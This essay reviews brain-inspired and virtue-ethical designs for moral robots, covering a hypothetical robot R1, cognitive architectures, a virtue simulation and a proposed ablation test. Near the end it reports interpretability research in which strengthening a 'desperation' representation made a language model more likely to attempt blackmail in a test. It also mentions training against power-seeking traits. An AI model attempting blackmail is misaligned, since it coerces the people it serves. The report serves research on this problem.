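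In another study that Richter discusses, Ganguli and colleagues adjusted how a language model assigned "he" and "she" to occupations. They could move the model towards using both pronouns equally or towards matching the actual proportion of women in each job, so somebody had to decide which was fairer.

Brain research becomes useful once somebody has chosen the values. If the site's managers already want R1 to stop stealing, evidence that repetition builds habits gives them a reason to penalise theft early.

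### Teaching a robot and understanding its reasons

Defenders of human-like designs can still claim that people would find such robots easier to teach and understand, even if a brain-like design doesn't make a robot moral. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025) suggests that agents that imitate human cognition may be more transparent and better at predicting what people will do, but may also inherit human biases.

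An agent can be taught moral rules without a brain-like design. Dargasz's agent, whose design was not based on the brain, learned them from a judge who gave reasons. The claim about teaching still has some appeal, because R1 learns by becoming attached to a mentor and copying it, which would be familiar to a trainer who has brought up children.

Separate modules could also make a robot's reasons easier to follow. If R1's log showed that the habit centre proposed a theft and the executive centre lost attention before it could promote a better idea, an engineer would know where to intervene. But any program with separate modules could keep such a log. Familiar module names can also mislead users, who may read that R1's "emotion centre" objected to a theft and assume that R1 felt sorry for R2.

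Human explanations are a poor model for a robot's. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues gave people a survey about moral principles, secretly reversed two of the statements they had responded to, and asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. A robot that explained itself as people do might also invent its reasons.

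### What working systems have achieved

Hajdas reviewed nine working systems for a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Three model human moral reasoning, and the other six are artificial moral agents:

| Architecture | Moral choice | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | A storytelling agent stops urging a user to wear a mask if the user reports an allergy | 64 people rated the agent |
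| DIARC | A robot enforcing social distancing refuses to photograph people in a bathroom | A check that it refuses |
| LIDA | A care agent decides whether to stop feeding one patient when it hears another call | None beyond running the simulation |
| Soar | A home robot grants, changes or refuses requests for food | A check that it picks the option with the highest score |
| ARCADIA | An agent carrying a green key resists picking up a yellow one | A check that it resists |
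| Cogent | A simulated drone considers a strike that could kill civilians | Engineers inspect its reasoning |

Almost all of the nine systems choose from a few actions that the programmers set in advance. They share no benchmark, and no two use the same architecture, so nobody can say which works best. Hajdas also finds that many of the systems, particularly the artificial agents, do not improve on programs that do similar jobs without a cognitive architecture.

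The storytelling agent was the only one of the six with a dedicated validation study, in which 64 participants rated how ethical, persuasive and engaging it seemed. These ratings measure the impression the agent made, so a skilled manipulator might also score well.

The researchers who modelled human reasoning compared their systems with human data or with findings from neuroscience. Bretz and Sun, for example, built two models with the Clarion architecture. The model based on conflict between emotion and reason matched people's judgements only partly, while the one driven by several competing motives reproduced all the main features of the data. This is some evidence for human-like processing, but a model also scores well on this kind of comparison when it matches people's bad judgements.

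Hajdas worked alone for ten weeks and searched for only three architectures by name. He also set out to exclude systems that use neural networks, so the review contains little about robots that learn. One of the nine architectures he included, Plebe's model, does consist of artificial neurons. It learned a single rule about fruit, and it is the only one of the nine that tries to reproduce the brain's moral circuitry closely.

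### Virtuous agents without brain regions

Stenseke argued in 2021 that artificial virtue is feasible if designers don't try to capture everything virtue means in a human life. His agents adjust their dispositions through experience and have no equivalent of an amygdala or striatum.

In Stenseke's later simulation, 100 agents live on an island with bridges to four others. Food grows on only one of the four at a time. Every day each agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. Agents can ask each other where the food is, call for help or beg. Three numbers between −1 and +1 represent each agent's honesty, courage and generosity. For example, an agent with honesty above 0 tells the truth about the food, and one with generosity above 0 shares.

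Courage determines which rescues an agent attempts. Each fall comes with a random stream level s between −1 (calm) and +1 (deadly), and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than s. The rescue succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2. If it fails, both agents drown. Compared with ignoring the call, a success saves one life and a failure costs one more, so the expected gain in lives is

(1 − s)/2 − (1 + s)/2 = −s

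A rescue attempt is worthwhile on average only when the stream level s is below 0, so the best courage for the group is 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness. If all stream levels are equally likely, agents with a courage of 0 save a net average of one life for every four calls. Agents with a courage of 1 attempt every rescue and, on average, lose as many lives as they save.

The agents learned to pursue one of three goals: their own interests, praise from others, or a mixture of selfish and selfless aims. In some runs they could also copy the virtues of an agent that had been more successful at the same goal. The table gives average deaths per day over ten runs, converted from Stenseke's scaled figures.

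| Goal | Learning from own experience | Also copying successful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Mixed | 9.2 | 9.0 |

A population that did not learn had 12.3 deaths per day. Its virtues still changed, because replacements for dead agents usually inherited the average of two other agents' virtues.

The same learning system produced the best and worst results, depending on the goal. Copying made the selfish population worse because its most successful agents were the most selfish. Praise helped only slightly, and the difference could be chance, since results without learning varied a lot between runs. Stenseke suggests praise encouraged agents to take reckless risks and give away food they needed.

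The simulated world is very simple. Each situation calls for only one virtue, so an agent never has to choose between honesty and kindness, and a low death rate does not show that the agents treated each other fairly. The simulation also did not include a brain-like agent, but it provides a baseline for VirtuosA. A programmer could put both kinds of agent on the islands with the same rewards and compare their death rates.

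### Should a robot copy the gaps in human virtue?

In *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue*, the psychologist Fraser Watts warns that human virtue is less consistent than virtue ethics usually assumes. He cites Hartshorne and May's findings about schoolchildren and Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968), which argued that personality in general depends more on the situation than people had thought.

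People also act against their own values. Watts reports that people who feel guilty about behaving badly often keep doing it, and that knowing about ethics hardly predicts other aspects of moral life. Many bystanders who fail to help in an emergency believe they are the kind of person who would. Researchers easily miss this gap between values and conduct when they rely on self-reports.

Weak links between single acts do not mean that character has no effect. If two single tests of honesty correlate at r, two sets of k similar tests should correlate at

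kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.2 and ten tests in each set, the correlation between the two sets' averages is 2/2.8, or about 0.71. A person's average honesty can therefore be fairly predictable even when any one act is not. That may be enough for choosing a friend, but a robot that is honest on average could still do serious harm with a single dishonest act.

Watts thinks a computer might keep its conduct in line with its values, but that an accurate model of human virtue would have to reproduce the conflict between the two. VirtuosA can do this. When its executive weight is low, R1 steals despite having a kind goal. A psychologist studying weakness of will might consider this a success, but a construction site manager would not.

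R1 should still respond to its situation. Watts suggests that whether people tell the truth depends partly on how much the truth matters and partly on what they can get away with. A designer has good reason to make R1 sensitive to what matters, so that it does not restart R2 while a technician's hand is in the gripper. But R1 should behave the same whether or not a supervisor is watching. It may also need to predict when people will fail to live up to their values, but it can do that without sharing that weakness.

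### Acting well and being virtuous

A person could push a child out of the path of a car, but so could a stone rolling down a hill. The philosopher Roger Crisp distinguishes between a virtuous action, which is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, and an action done virtuously, which also requires the right reasons and a firm disposition. Aristotelian critics of machine virtue use this distinction to argue that a robot could perform virtuous actions without being virtuous. They accept that a robot trained to protect children may act more like the person than the stone, but deny that present or near-future robots have what virtue requires.

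These critics argue that robots lack the right feelings and have no character that shows over a whole life. A robot calculates what to do from its training data rather than acting, as a virtuous person does, for reasons that are part of who it is. Practical wisdom also depends on living and on having some idea of what a good life is. Nobody can supply it as a dataset, because there is no agreed collection of moral truths to train on.

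VirtuosA meets these conditions only in part. R1 can develop stable dispositions, but its emotion centre produces a number, and its habit centre can repeat a kind act without representing why the act is kind. If R1 helps R2 only because its executive centre overcomes a habit of stealing, Aristotle would call that self-control rather than virtue, because a virtuous person does the right thing gladly.

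Some replies put more weight on behaviour. John Danaher argued in 2020 that if a robot behaves roughly like beings with moral status, people should grant it moral status too. His argument is about how people should treat robots, and does not by itself establish that a robot can deserve praise or blame.

Another reply is that virtue comes in degrees. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* describes people acquiring virtue in stages, as they become more sensitive to what goes into a virtuous action and better able to control it. On this view, R1 might be partway to virtue, and its progress would depend on its perception, imagination and foresight as well as its actions.

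Critics may also be asking machines to be too human. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* imagines a highly capable AI whose body, needs and sense of time differ so much from ours that its virtues would seem strange to us. The philosopher Ohlhorst writes that, in a way, all development of competent AI systems aims at virtues. These broader ideas of virtue make it easier for a machine to count as virtuous, but they weaken the case for copying the brain, since a machine's own virtues might not need anything like an amygdala.

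The dispute matters most when a robot's mistake could kill someone. In discussing autonomous weapons, Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could in principle make the judgements that Aristotle would expect of a responsible adult. If it could not, the people who build and deploy the weapon would remain responsible for what it did, however well it performed in tests.

### Robots run by large learned models

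Many research robots now use foundation models, large networks trained on huge amounts of text, images and other data. In *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*, Morasso (2026) argues that these models are intelligent but "disembodied" and ethically neutral by design. He thinks people develop ethics because they have bodies, grow up and learn from others. He favours robots that, like babies, begin with a few basic abilities and learn in close contact with human companions. He would eventually run them on neuromorphic chips, which process and store information together, as neurons do.

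Morasso offers an argument, not an experiment, and it has the same weakness as the argument from the brain, since cruel people also have bodies, childhoods and companions. Neuromorphic chips may save energy, but that does not affect whether a robot would steal. Morasso acknowledges that engineers still lack a general theory for programming these chips. He also sees a continuing role for foundation models, provided trained people supervise their decisions.

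In 2025 Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether foundation models can recognise bad robot behaviour and draws partly on hospital injury reports. They also had a language model write rules for robots. With the best of these rules, the model's answers agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with rules written by people. The benchmark covers far more situations than the hand-built systems in Hajdas's review. But it tests answers to questions, and a robot that answers correctly may still do the wrong thing, as people do.

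Developers can also train a model's character. Richter discusses work by Kundu and colleagues, who used written principles to discourage a language model from expressing traits such as a desire for power. He doubts that this is enough, because the traits are more psychological than moral. A modest robot with no wish for power could still treat people unfairly.

### Brain-like representations that nobody designed

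In 2026, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, reported finding workspace-like and emotion-like representations in language models, with Gurnee and colleagues publishing their findings in July. A workspace-like representation would make information available to many processes in the network, much as LIDA's broadcast does, even though no programmer built a module for it.

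The work on emotion is directly relevant to conduct. An Anthropic team found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models, has representations of emotion concepts such as desperation and calm. Artificially strengthening the representation of desperation made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while strengthening calm made it less likely. Because the researchers changed the representations and observed the effect, this is better evidence than a correlation, just as brain stimulation can show more than a scan.

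These findings weaken the case for building an emotion module by hand, because training can produce something with a similar function. The resemblance may come from the text that language models learn from, since people often write about emotions, so the findings do not show that a robot needs a brain-like layout. They also do not show that the models feel anything.

Hand-built modules are still easier for an engineer to control. VirtuosA's emotion centre has known inputs and outputs, and a programmer could switch it off completely. A representation in a trained network may overlap with many others, so suppressing it could have side effects. In either kind of system, emotion can lead to good or bad conduct, as the experiment with desperation and calm shows.

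### An ablation test

An ablation test removes part of a system and measures what changes. If somebody built VirtuosA, a useful test would compare the complete robot with these versions:

| Version | What a change in behaviour would show |
|---|---|
| The "amygdala" becomes "module 5" in the code | A programming error, because a name should have no effect |
| The module is missing after training | The trained robot relied on the module |
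| The module is missing from the start | The module affects what the robot learns |
| An ordinary network of similar size replaces the module | The module's particular design matters |
| One general learner replaces all the modules | Dividing the robot into modules matters |

Every version would need the same rewards and mentor. The experimenter would count thefts, helpful repairs, harmful repairs and deliveries, including in situations the robot had not met in training. The experiment should include cases where a repair is the wrong choice, such as when a technician has switched R2 off. Counting deliveries would help show whether a robot steals less only because it barely moves.

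Suppose R1 steals in 10% of encounters with its emotion centre and 20% without it. The experimenter would need about 200 independent encounters for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Encounters with the same robot are not independent, because they all depend on what that robot learned, so the experimenter would have to train many robots separately. Removing modules in pairs would also help, since one module may take over when another is missing.

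Experimenters have to avoid designing a test that guarantees its own result. Hajdas reports that Plebe's later study concluded that moral reasoning requires an intact amygdala. In Plebe's earlier model, the angry face reached the rest of the network only through the amygdala, so the model could hardly have learned the rule without the amygdala. A fairer test would give the robot another route to the same information.

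The test could also check for human-like processing. If VirtuosA's emotion centre works like the basolateral amygdala, removing it should make R1 less willing to sacrifice one robot to save five, as in van Honk's patients. If R1 became more willing, the effect would be more like that of ventromedial damage. The name "emotion centre" would then be wrong, though the module might still be worth keeping because it prevented thefts.
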